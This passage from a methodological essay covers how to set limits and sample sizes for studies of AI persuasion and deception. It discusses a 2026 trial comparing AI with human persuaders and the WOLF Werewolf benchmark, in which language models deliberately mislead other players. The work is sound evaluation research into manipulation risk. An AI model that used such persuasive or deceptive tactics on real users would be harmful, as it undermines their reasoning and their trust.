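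For persuasion, the test runs in the opposite direction, because the worry is that the AI will do better than the comparator. A designer might require that the AI's advantage over a human persuader be less than half of that persuader's established effect. The lower bound on the effect of the teacher's video is 7.2 points on the 0–100 scale, so the limit is 3.6. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was about 0.35 points ahead of the video. The 95% interval calculated from the reported p-value extends to about 1.7 points, so the chatbot would pass. This is only an illustration, because nobody fixed that limit before the study.

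The same rule gives a limit of 0.7 points for campaign contact before a ballot measure. It gives no limit for contact just before a general election, because the lower bound is below zero. The FDA warns of this problem in non-inferiority trials, which may be uninformative about treatments for conditions such as depression and pain, where even good trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo.

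The rule makes more sense for drugs than for persuasion. A new drug that loses all of the old drug's benefit may be no better than a placebo, so M1 marks a real boundary. Persuasion has no matching boundary. An AI whose advantage over a human equals the human's entire effect is twice as persuasive as the human, but researchers would still need to decide whether that is dangerous.

Even in medicine, people dispute the fraction. In its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, called the choice of how much effect to preserve subjective and probably "in many cases not well-understood". In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency does not accept a fraction alone as clinical justification. If the existing drug has a large effect, losing much of it may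 still be unacceptable. For safety questions, the agency wants the margin to rest on something like an acceptable increase in risk, as in the harm method. The FDA's guidance does not cover safety comparisons.

The FDA's requirement for evidence that the existing drug worked in the new trial does transfer well to persuasion studies. A careless drug trial makes two treatments look alike, and inattentive participants in a persuasion study would likewise shrink the effects of both the AI and the human until the AI seemed to have no advantage. Drug researchers often have to rely on old trials to show that the comparator works, but persuasion researchers can usually add a group that receives no message and check directly whether the human persuader changed anyone's views.

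### Limits that describe studies rather than harm

Many researchers take the limit from a convention. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested labels for differences measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), with 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the standard deviation is 20 points, a researcher who treats anything below "small" as negligible would set the limit at 4 points, which is more than the advantage that GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 had over a written message in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

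Cohen's d also depends on how much ratings vary among the people in the study. A 3-point effect is 0.15 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points and 0.10 if it is 30, although opinion moves equally far in both cases. In the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens recommends setting limits in raw units such as points or votes, partly because converting them from standard deviations biases the test.

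Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" rule, which Lakens explains, sets the limit at the effect that an earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting. The name comes from an analogy in which an astronomer reports seeing a planet through a small telescope. If a colleague with a larger telescope finds nothing there, that contradicts the report, even though a planet too small for either telescope might exist.

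Lakens applies the rule to an experiment by Zhong and Liljenquist with 30 people per group, which had a 33% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. One replication was too small to rule out an effect of that size, but a second, much larger one ruled it out. Researchers need roughly 2.5 times the original number of participants to have about an 80% chance of ruling out such an effect when the true effect is zero.

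This rule works when the question is whether a new study contradicts an old one, for example when a laboratory repeats a small experiment that seemed to show a model manipulating people. It works poorly as a safety limit because it allows more persuasion when the earlier study was smaller. The hypothetical study with 100 people per arm gives a limit of 4.3 points, and one with 25 per arm gives about 8.7. An earlier study with 100,000 people per arm would give 0.14 points, which might be far stricter than anyone needs.

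A team's budget can also determine the limit, whether or not the team says so. A team that can afford 100 people per arm, and wants a 90% chance of showing that a harmless AI's effect is below the limit, must accept a limit of about 8.3 points. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't test the right one. It asks companies to acknowledge instead that they can't show what they set out to show. A team studying AI persuasion in that position could publish its estimate without claiming to have ruled anything out.

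Lakens describes another approach, the anchor-based method, which relies on the changes participants notice in themselves. In a study of mood by Anvari and Lakens, people rated their feelings twice, several days apart, and said whether they had changed. Those who reported a little change had moved by just under 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so 0.3 became the smallest change worth caring about. Researchers could do the same with opinions, but people may not notice that they have been manipulated, and unnoticed influence is part of the worry.

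### Small averages and large effects on a few people

All of these methods produce a limit on the average effect, which can be small even when the AI has a large effect on a few people. Suppose an AI leaves 98% of people unmoved and shifts the other 2% by 40 points on a 100-point scale. The average effect is 0.8 points. A study with 760 people per arm and a limit of 3 points would clear this AI about two times in three, and a larger study would clear it more often. In the smaller study, only about 15 people in the AI arm would be susceptible. If the AI talked to 10 million people, it would shift 200,000 of them by 40 points.

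A larger sample does not help when an effect is concentrated in a few susceptible people, because the average effect really is small. If researchers can identify those people beforehand, for instance because the concern is about people in financial distress, they can recruit from that group and set a separate limit for it. Ruling out a 10-point effect within the group takes about 70 people per arm, but if only 2% of the public belong to it, researchers would have to screen about 7,000 people to find the 140 they need.

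If nobody knows who is susceptible, the researchers can compare how many people in each arm make a very large shift. They cannot identify the susceptible individuals, since each person experiences only one arm and some people will change their answers by 30 points for reasons unrelated to the study. If 1% of the people who read a text do so, the AI in the example would raise that figure to nearly 3%. Roughly 1,700 people per arm would usually be enough to rule out a rise of 1 percentage point if the AI caused none. Before seeing the data, the researchers would have to decide what counts as a very large shift and how many are too many. They would also have to follow up with the people who made very large shifts to learn whether they acted on their new opinions.

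Evidence from human campaigns is mixed on how much persuasive effects vary between people. Coppock and colleagues conclude that their advertisements had similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, in contested states and elsewhere. They rely partly on statistical tests that mostly found no significant variation, which is weak evidence on its own. One of the four tests did find significant variation, and *Errata*, the article's correction notice, changes the p-value for another from 0.96 to 0.0961. Comparing broad groups would also miss a susceptible 2% of people scattered across all of them.

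Campaigns have found groups of persuadable voters even when the average effect was close to zero. In a summary for practitioners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to learn which voters responded, then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Finding these voters took a large field operation. An AI that holds millions of conversations could learn who responds as it goes, so a limit on its average effect among randomly chosen people may understate what a determined user could achieve.

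### Who sets the limit, and when

Statisticians have no special authority to decide how much influence to tolerate, because that is a judgement about risk. The developer has a commercial reason to prefer a high limit. The European Medicines Agency recommends that companies consult experts in the field or patient representatives about margins. For AI persuasion, developers might consult election officials, fraud investigators and members of groups that manipulators are likely to target. A regulator could set the limit, or a developer could propose one and have outside reviewers approve it before the study starts.

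The timing matters because anyone who has seen the data can choose a limit that the data will satisfy. In the study with 934 people per arm, the test rejected advantages above 3.2 points, so a developer who then announced a limit of 4 would report success. If the test had rejected only advantages above 4.2 points, the developer could have announced a limit of 5. The AI would pass every time, and the stated 5% error rate would no longer hold. The agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, since a company can hardly convince anyone that the results did not influence it. A team that fixed no limit beforehand can still report the smallest one that its data would have rejected, and leave readers to judge whether that is low enough.

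A limit fixed early can later become unsuitable. The agency accepts that a margin may no longer be appropriate if the comparator performs differently from what the company assumed. For example, suppose researchers based a limit on the past success of a persuasive video. If the video persuades nobody in the new study, the limit has lost its basis and the researchers should not use it to clear the AI.

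The agency also refuses to let companies widen a margin at the planning stage because they expect the drug to have other advantages. Companies should demonstrate those advantages separately, and the agency weighs them when it judges the drug as a whole. A developer may likewise think that a very useful assistant deserves a looser limit on persuasion, but that argument belongs in the release decision, where others can see the trade-off.

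### Whether an agreed number is possible

No developer or regulator appears to have published a numerical smallest effect of concern for persuasion or deception that a study with human participants could test. Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure. The alert thresholds in its Gemini 3 Pro report apply to the company's own test scores, and the report does not state how much harm they correspond to. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm" but does not quantify it.

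Researchers have not agreed on which units to use for the smallest effect of concern. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating its o1 model a "medium" persuasion risk mainly on how persuasive people judged its messages to be, because such judgements rarely match the actual change in attitudes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tests whether each model can persuade another AI, playing a voter, to take a randomly chosen position. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. A success rate against a simulated voter may be useful for ranking models, but it can't be compared with an election margin.

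Two deeper problems cast doubt on using a single number. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm that manipulation does through its results from the harm in the process itself, which undermines a person's ability to reason even when it changes nothing. Anyone who cares mainly about the process would need to limit how often the model uses manipulative tactics, because no limit on the effect is adequate. The size of a shift also doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A chatbot that shifts opinion by 5 points with accurate evidence may be doing good, while one that shifts it by 2 points with lies is not, yet a limit between those values would pass only the second.

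Drug regulators have set numerical margins even when the right value was contestable, though they have not always chosen the same ones. In the 1990s the FDA accepted a margin of 20 percentage points for antibiotics when the better drug succeeded in 70% to 79% of patients, while European regulators proposed 10. Each figure applied to a particular type of drug and outcome, which made it possible to debate. Something similar looks achievable for AI, with one limit for votes in a named type of election and another for losses to a named type of fraud. A universal limit for "persuasion" would apply the same figure to accurate health advice and investment scams.

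## How many participants a persuasion study needs

Once researchers have chosen the smallest effect that would concern them, the number of participants they need depends on whether they want to detect an effect of that size or rule it out.

### Finding a difference and excluding one

To find a difference, each arm needs

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / D² people.

σ is the standard deviation of the ratings within an arm, and D is the true difference the researchers want to be able to detect. As in the minimum detectable effect, z₁ is 1.96, the number of standard errors required for significance, and z₂ is 0.84, the number added for 80% power. The factor of 2 is included because both arms contribute chance error. With a standard deviation of 20 and a difference of 3 points, n is 2 × 400 × 7.85 / 9, or about 698 people per arm.

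To exclude a difference, the researchers need

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / (M − d)² people per arm.

M is the margin, here the smallest effect of concern, and d is the expected true difference. For a one-sided test at 5%, z₁ falls to 1.645 because the whole error rate is on one side. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power*, a page of teaching notes, gives the same formula with small-sample corrections that hardly matter for hundreds of people. If the AI has no true advantage, ruling out a 3-point advantage takes about 550 people per arm.

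Excluding an effect takes fewer participants than finding it only because the exclusion test is one-sided. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, an article on clinical trials, calls the two problems symmetrical, and with ordinary 95% intervals both require 698 participants.

The table gives the numbers for a 3-point margin, a standard deviation of 20 and an 80% chance of success.

| Goal | True advantage of the AI | People per arm |
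|---|---|---|
| Find a 3-point difference | 3 points | 698 |
| Exclude a 3-point advantage, one-sided | −1 point | 310 |
| Exclude a 3-point advantage, one-sided | 0 points | 550 |
| Exclude a 3-point advantage, one-sided | 1 point | 1,237 |
| Exclude a 3-point advantage, one-sided | 2 points | 4,947 |
| Show equivalence within 3 points either way | 0 points | 762 |

The realistic figure to plan for is 1,237 people per arm. A study that aims to rule out a 3-point advantage has to distinguish the true advantage from 3 points, and the number of participants it needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. If the true advantage is 1 point, the gap is only 2 points. Researchers rarely have grounds to expect the full 3-point gap, because a new model is usually meant to be better than the last one and a conversation usually persuades more than a page of text. If they plan for no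 advantage and recruit 550 people per arm, but the AI's true advantage is 1 point, they have only about an even chance of showing that it is below 3 points. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, calls this the most common reason that equivalence trials fail, but cites no evidence for the ranking.

The same reasoning shows when a study isn't worth running. If the researchers expect an advantage of 2 points, they need nearly 5,000 people per arm, and if they expect 3 or more, no number is enough. A wrong guess about how much the ratings vary matters just as much. If the standard deviation is 30 instead of 20, the number of people needed per arm also rises from 550 to 1,237.

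Showing equivalence in both directions with an 80% chance of success takes about 762 people per arm, as many as a one-sided test needs for a 90% chance. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a widely used set of online tools, use a formula from the statistician Steven Julious that splits the 20% risk of failure evenly between the two sides, which raises z₂ to 1.28.

Conversations with a model cost much less than conversations with a paid expert, so researchers who compare the two can recruit more people for the AI arm. By Penn State's formula for unequal arms, a study with six AI conversations for every human one needs about 321 human conversations and 1,924 AI ones to rule out a 3-point difference when the true difference is zero. The human arm needs at least 275 conversations, however many the researchers add to the AI arm.

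### Yes-or-no outcomes

Signing a petition, giving money or falling for a fraud is a yes-or-no outcome. Its spread depends on how common it is, so the formula uses the two rates:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (M − d)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of people who say yes in each arm, and p(1 − p) is largest when half say yes. To detect a difference rather than rule one out, researchers replace M − d with the difference they want to detect and use 1.96 for z₁. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) give this version in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*.

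Suppose 20% of people sign after reading a text. Detecting a rise to 23% takes about 2,940 people per arm. Ruling out a 3-point rise takes about 2,200 per arm if the AI has no advantage, and about 5,040 if it actually raises signing by 1 point. Ruling out a 3-point difference in either direction takes about 3,050 per arm when there is no true difference, by the formula for percentages that Sealed Envelope uses.

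Rare outcomes vary less, but they usually come with smaller margins. In the fraud example above, the margin was a rise of half a percentage point in the share of victims. If 2% of people fall for an ordinary scam, ruling out that rise takes about 9,700 people per arm, even when the AI has no effect.

In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues planned for 1,000 people for each of eight persuasion strategies and 2,000 controls. That was more than enough to detect that the AI raised signing by about 20 percentage points. But a comparison of two strategies, with 1,000 people each, could rule out only differences larger than about 4.5 points if a fifth of people sign, or 5.6 points if half do.

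### What lowers the number

Asking people for their opinion before the conversation as well as after it reduces the required sample size the most. Much of the spread in ratings reflects what people already thought, and researchers can remove that part by adjusting for the earlier answer. If the two answers correlate at r, the number of participants needed is multiplied by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, the realistic 1,237 people per arm becomes about 445.

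Researchers long avoided asking participants the same question before and after treatment because they feared that people would stick to their first answer to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared asking once with asking twice across six studies and found that the results tended to be the same. Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six classic experiments on 13,163 US adults and found that asking twice shrank the effects slightly but consistently. They still recommend asking twice for most research because the gain in precision outweighs the small bias.

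That advice suits someone who wants an accurate estimate, but the direction of the bias matters when the aim is to rule out an effect. Suppose the limit is 3 points and asking first shrinks effects by a tenth, so that an AI with a true advantage of 3 points appears to have one of 2.7. A study designed to have an 80% chance of clearing a harmless AI would then clear this one about 8% of the time instead of 5%. A larger study would clear it even more often, because it could better distinguish 2.7 from 3. Researchers can guard against this by using a slightly stricter limit, or by asking a random part of the sample only afterwards and comparing the effects.

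Having each person discuss several topics also greatly reduces the number of participants needed. Suppose each participant has three conversations, all in the same arm, and one person's answers correlate at 0.2. Ruling out an effect of 3 points then takes about 770 conversations per arm instead of 550, but only 257 people. The number of people falls further if each person encounters both the AI and the comparator, because differences between people then largely cancel out.

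In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 453 people rated government spending described once as "welfare" and once as "assistance to the poor". Using both answers instead of only the first cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. Matching that precision with one answer per person would take more than four times as many people.

The danger is carryover, where the first treatment changes how someone responds to the second. Randomizing the order removes the resulting bias only if the average carryover is the same in both orders. Otherwise the combined estimate is off by half the difference. Suppose talking to the AI first makes people more open to argument, so that the written text that follows moves them 2 points further than it otherwise would, while reading the text first has no such effect. An AI with a 3-point advantage over the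 text would then seem to have a 2-point advantage.

Many researchers test for carryover and combine the answers if the test is nonsignificant. This is the same mistake as clearing an AI because its effect was nonsignificant. Liu and Zhang prove that under mild conditions the carryover test has less power than the test of the effect itself. When they added an artificial carryover of 0.20 points on a three-point scale to the welfare data, the test did not detect it. They recommend arguing from the design that carryover should be equal, then reporting how large a difference in carryover would overturn the conclusion. For the published studies they checked, plausible differences mostly would not overturn it. Researchers can also always report the first conversation alone, since it is a valid experiment by itself.

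These savings assume that the extra questions and conversations don't drive people away, as *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out.

### What raises the number

A study has to start with more people than its analysis needs, because some will drop out or be excluded. In the first petition experiment, the researchers assigned 8,412 people to groups, but 339 left before giving an answer and 73 failed an attention check, so 8,000 remained. At that rate of loss, a study that needs 1,237 people per arm has to start with about 1,300 per arm.

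Recruiting more people restores the precision lost to dropout but doesn't remove any bias. If 5% of the AI arm leaves, and those people would have moved 20 points further than the ones who stayed, the measured effect is 1 point too small. Researchers can check how large this bias could be with Lee bounds, which trim the highest or the lowest scores from the arm that kept more people and recalculate the effect. The lower bound must stay above zero to support a claim that an AI persuades, and the upper bound must stay below the margin to support a rule-out claim.

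Inattentive participants dilute the effect. If one person in ten ignores the conversation, a 3-point effect among the rest averages 2.7 points across the arm, and detecting it takes about 862 people per arm instead of 698. To compensate in a rule-out study, researchers need to lower the limit from 3 points to 2.7, which raises the number per arm from 550 to about 679. They should also screen for attention before the conversation, because an AI that sends long messages may make people stop reading, and excluding those people afterwards would make the arms differ.

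A ceiling effect has much the same result. Someone who already rates a policy at 100 can't move any higher. If a quarter of the participants start there, an AI that moves everyone else by 4 points shows an average effect of 3 points. When measuring opinions, researchers can avoid this by choosing positions that most participants don't already hold. When measuring signing or donating, though, the petition experiments suggest that leaving out existing supporters would hide much of the effect.

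### When one persuader holds many conversations

A comparison with human persuaders also needs a larger sample. Each persuader usually talks to many people, and a good one does well in most conversations, so results from the same persuader are similar. Twenty conversations with one canvasser therefore provide less information about canvassers in general than one conversation with each of twenty canvassers.

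The design effect says how much this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per persuader and ρ (rho) is the within-cluster correlation, the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from differences between persuaders. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative.

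Suppose 43 persuaders hold 30 conversations each, and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the 1,290 conversations are worth about 527. The study seemed to have more than twice the 550 that it needed, and it actually has slightly too few. Recruiting more persuaders helps far more than getting more conversations out of the same ones:

| Persuaders | Conversations each | Total conversations | Effective conversations |
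|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 30 | 1,290 | 527 |
| 43 | 60 | 2,580 | 653 |
| 86 | 15 | 1,290 | 759 |
| 86 | 30 | 2,580 | 1,053 |

With 43 persuaders the effective number can never exceed 860, which is 43 divided by 0.05.

Researchers who ignore the clustering will think their estimate is more precise than it is. Suppose both arms have 1,290 conversations and only the human arm is clustered. An analysis that treats every conversation as independent would clear an AI with a true 3-point advantage about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

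Researchers seldom know ρ beforehand, which is the main weakness of the calculation. Rutterford and colleagues suggest either assuming a cautiously high value, which can make a trial needlessly large, or accounting for the uncertainty in the calculation. They also warn that the simple formula underestimates the number of participants needed when clusters vary in size, as they will when some persuaders talk to more participants than others. Measuring opinions before the persuasion attempt helps here too, since it is probably the most effective way to reduce ρ.

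### The 2026 trial of AI against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with human persuaders. It covers four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people recruited online. Participants typed with a partner for 2 to 10 turns and weren't told whether it was a person or one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of 10 UK policy positions, and conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

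Each group of human persuaders was more skilled than the last. The first groups were 132 randomly chosen laypeople and 87 winners of a four-round persuasion tournament. The next was 56 elite competitive debaters, who could research their issues in advance, practised live and competed for bonuses of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The third experiment used 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

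| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 6.0 | 4.6 to 7.4 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters after coaching, against a slowed AI | 43 | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 |

Compared with the control group, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The last row is for a version of the AI limited to messages about as short and slow as the debaters'. Normally the AI sent about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. This version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

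A fourth experiment measured behaviour. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised giving by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6%, a lead of 14.7 percentage points for the AI (11.3 to 18.1). That interval is more than twice as wide as the ones for opinions, although the AI arm had 1,528 people and the canvassers' arm 1,019. Its width implies a standard deviation of roughly 40 points. With that much variation, excluding a 3-point difference in giving takes about 2,200 people per arm, even if the true difference is zero.

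The researchers made no power calculation. They recruited as many people as time, budget and the recruitment platform allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per human group. This was enough to detect the effects because they were large, and it would also have given enough precision for many rule-out studies. The standard errors for opinions were about 0.75 points, so if the AI's true lead had been 1 point, a one-sided test against a 3-point margin would have ruled out a lead that large about 85% of the time.

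The result for the slowed AI is nonsignificant but informative, because the interval excludes a lead of more than 1.6 points. These data support the claim that this AI, at human speed, was at most slightly better than the coached debaters. The result on coaching is less clear. The researchers write that coaching "did not significantly improve human persuasiveness", but their interval for the improvement runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points. The debaters moved opinions by about 8 points before coaching, so coaching may have made them nearly a third more persuasive.

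Dropout was between 3.5% and 5.0%. In the first two experiments it was lower in the AI and control arms than in the human arms, but the AI's lead stayed above zero under Lee bounds. That lead was 8.7 points among people who started with fairly low support for the position and 3.7 among those who started with fairly high support. The researchers say the ceiling problem may partly explain this difference.

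### Few persuaders and few topics

The researchers estimated that persuaders in the same group differed surprisingly little, with a standard deviation between them of about 0.7 points, pooled across groups. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between ratings for the same persuader is about 0.001, far below the 0.05 in the worked example. The 43 coached debaters held 1,081 conversations, about 25 each, and at that correlation these provide as much information as about 1,050 independent conversations.

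This low estimate is uncertain, however. The elite debaters held about 18 conversations each, so chance alone moves each debater's average by more than 4 points, and a true spread of 2 points between debaters would often go undetected. So the estimate is a poor basis for planning another study, especially one whose persuaders vary more than debaters who trained for the same task.

The small number of persuaders also weakens a claim about experts in general. None of the trial's 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's, but the method pulls each estimate towards the group average. When the researchers removed that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. But with 18 conversations, a debater who was truly 3 points better than the AI would score significantly higher only about one time in six. The groups may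 also include no exceptional persuaders. If one person in fifty could beat the AI, a group of 56 debaters would include no such person about a third of the time, and a group of 19 canvassers about two-thirds of the time.

The 19 canvassers in the opinion experiment all came from one firm and probably shared training and habits, so for a claim about professional canvassers they are closer to one independent unit than to 19. The researchers note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might people whom the audience already knows and trusts. The experiment's software also kept participants from pasting text and human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed the humans.

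The choice of topics needs separate treatment. Every persuader group and the AI argued about the same 10 issues, so it doesn't matter that some issues are harder than others, but it does matter if the AI's lead changes from one issue to another. That lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, though some of that range is chance. The researchers' statistical model treats the 10 issues as fixed, so their intervals describe what would happen if other people discussed the same issues. They don't cover the error from picking these 10 out of all the issues in British politics.

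Suppose an AI's true lead varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 points. In a study with 10 issues, this variation alone gives the average lead a standard error of 0.63 points, and recruiting more participants can't reduce it. Using 40 issues would halve it. A bound on the average also leaves room for larger leads on single issues. An AI with an average lead of 1 point would lead by more than 3 on about one issue in six. Someone who wants to rule out a 3-point advantage on politics in general therefore needs to sample many issues and state whether the limit applies to the average or to each issue.

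### What remains to be ruled out in text dialogue

The trial shows that, in text conversations with strangers, these models persuade people more than the laypeople, debaters and canvassers whom the researchers recruited. A developer can no longer plausibly assume that a current model has no advantage over humans in this setting. A new study could still rule out an advantage above some larger size, or an effect on other outcomes such as votes, large donations or opinions months later.

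Observers disagree about how well the result applies outside the survey. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, judges that AI's overall persuasive ability is between the median human's and the median professional's. He gives more weight to the modest real-world effects seen so far than to contrived experiments, and argues that giving away part of a pound may not predict how people make ordinary donations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further, arguing that the advantage has not translated to the real world, because an AI that wins arguments still can't make people listen. Both points concern reach and setting, which a larger sample would not change.

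In September 2026 the researchers asked participants in the trial's first three experiments for their opinions again, a median of 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and its lead over humans was 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). For donations they detected no lasting difference between the AI and the canvassers, but the interval runs from −2.2 to 5.0 points. They had not preregistered this follow-up.

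If the limit is 3 points, these data rule out a lasting 3-point lead over humans, but not a lasting 3-point effect compared with no persuasion. If the true lasting effect is 1.9 points, a study would need follow-up answers from about 7,800 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below 3. That is nearly three times as many follow-up answers as this trial collected, and more people than took part in it.

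## How many games a deception study needs

Researchers often test deception with a social deduction game, in which a few players have a secret role and win by misleading everyone else. In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, the deceivers kill one player each night. Each day the survivors discuss who the deceivers are and vote to exile someone. The deceivers win once they are as numerous as the other players, and the other players win if they exile every deceiver.

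*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game Werewolf for eight language-model players, with two werewolves, four villagers, a Seer who checks one player's role each night and a Doctor who protects one player. The simplest score is the deceivers' win rate. Researchers also measure the detection rate, which is how often the other players or an outside judge identify the deceivers, and collect suspicion ratings, which are players' estimates of how likely a speaker is to be lying. In WOLF, speakers also privately label their own statements as honest or deceptive, and the scoring treats those labels as the truth.

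### One game is one observation

WOLF's games averaged 32 scored statements, and the other players rated each one. Ratings within a game depend on each other. For example, a Seer who exposes a werewolf on the first day affects nearly every later rating and vote. The game is therefore the independent unit, so 100 games with 3,200 statements count as 100 observations.

Researchers can still analyse individual votes or statements if they use clustered standard errors, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended for tests of language models. Suppose four games have ten votes each, and 8, 2, 7 and 3 of those votes go to a werewolf. The overall rate is 50%. Treating the 40 votes as independent gives a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. To get the clustered version, the researchers

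- add up each game's deviations from the overall average, which gives 3, −3, 2 and −2 votes
- square these totals and add them, which gives 26
- take the square root, about 5.1, and divide it by the 40 votes.

The result is 12.7 points. If votes within a game were unrelated, the two methods would give about the same answer.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, found differences of this kind in ordinary benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, clustering by passage gave a standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 from treating the questions as independent. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

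### The arithmetic of win rates

If a model wins 55 of 100 games as the deceiver, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%. The result is consistent with a true win rate below 50% and with one of nearly two in three.

When win rates are near 50%, the earlier formula for yes-or-no outcomes gives about 1,570 games per arm to detect a 5-point difference between two models with 80% power. Ruling out a 5-point advantage with a one-sided test takes about 1,237 games per arm if the true advantage is zero, and about 1,930 if it is 1 point.

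| Games per arm | Difference the study finds 80% of the time | Advantage it excludes 80% of the time, if the true advantage is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.8 points | 17.6 points |
| 400 | 9.9 points | 8.8 points |
| 1,237 | 5.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,570 | 5.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |

Games between models run fast enough to make the larger numbers practical. WOLF's games took 12 to 13 minutes each on one workstation, so 1,237 games in each of two arms would take about three weeks. The human Mafia games discussed below, by contrast, needed 460 participants for 44 games. At that rate, 1,237 games would need nearly 13,000 people.

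### Luck, teammates and opponents

Win rate is an imprecise measure of deception because many other things affect who wins. In a simplified version of WOLF where the Doctor never saves anyone and players exile a random survivor each day, the werewolves win 77% of games without having to deceive anybody, compared with 70% in WOLF itself.

Now suppose better lying makes each day's vote a tenth less likely to fall on a werewolf. In the simplified game, the werewolves' win rate rises only from 77% to 81%. A study would need about 1,700 games per arm to detect that difference 80% of the time. With 100 games per arm, it would detect the difference about one time in ten. Two models can therefore differ in how well they deceive even when a study finds no significant difference in their win rates.

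Teammates dilute the effect further, because a model that plays one of the two werewolves beside a fixed partner controls only part of the team's result. If half of the model's advantage reaches the win rate, a 5-point limit on its own contribution becomes a 2.5-point limit on the team's win rate, and ruling out an effect of that size takes about 4,950 games per arm.

When copies of one model fill every seat, a new version that improves equally at lying and at spotting lies may have the same win rate as a deceiver as the old one. It might still be much better at deceiving people. Researchers who want to compare deceivers should change only the model in the deceiver's seat. They can also measure deception more directly, for example by recording whether the players exile a werewolf on the first day. This gives one result per game, before most of the later luck can affect it.

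### What WOLF's 100 games establish

Agarwal and colleagues ran 100 games. The werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a declared winner. The confidence interval for the werewolves' win rate runs from about 60% to 78%, which includes the 77% they would win in the simplified game if players were exiled at random. Leaving out the games without a declared winner would raise the rate to 87.5%, so how a study counts those games can affect the result more than chance error does.

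The suspicion ratings are more informative. By the final round, players' average suspicion was 62.0% for werewolves and 45.0% for villagers, with standard errors of 1.2 and 0.9 points. Agarwal and colleagues correctly calculated these errors across games. If the two averages were independent, the confidence interval for the 17-point gap would be about 14 to 20 points. Both averages come from the same games, so the correct interval may be somewhat narrower or wider, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

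The paper's counts are harder to trust. The abstract gives 7,320 statements, but 100 games with 32.4 statements each would produce 3,240. The table of results by role covers 324, which is ten games' worth. The abstract says werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of turns, but in that table they labelled 56 of 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. If the suspicion ratings also come from ten games, and the researchers calculated the standard errors as if there were 100, the interval for the gap would run from about 8 to 26 points.

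Even with consistent counts, WOLF could not support a rule-out claim. It does not name the model tested and has no comparator. Another 100 games with a different model as the werewolves would give 80% power to detect only differences in win rate of about 18 percentage points or more.

### Twenty-eight human games

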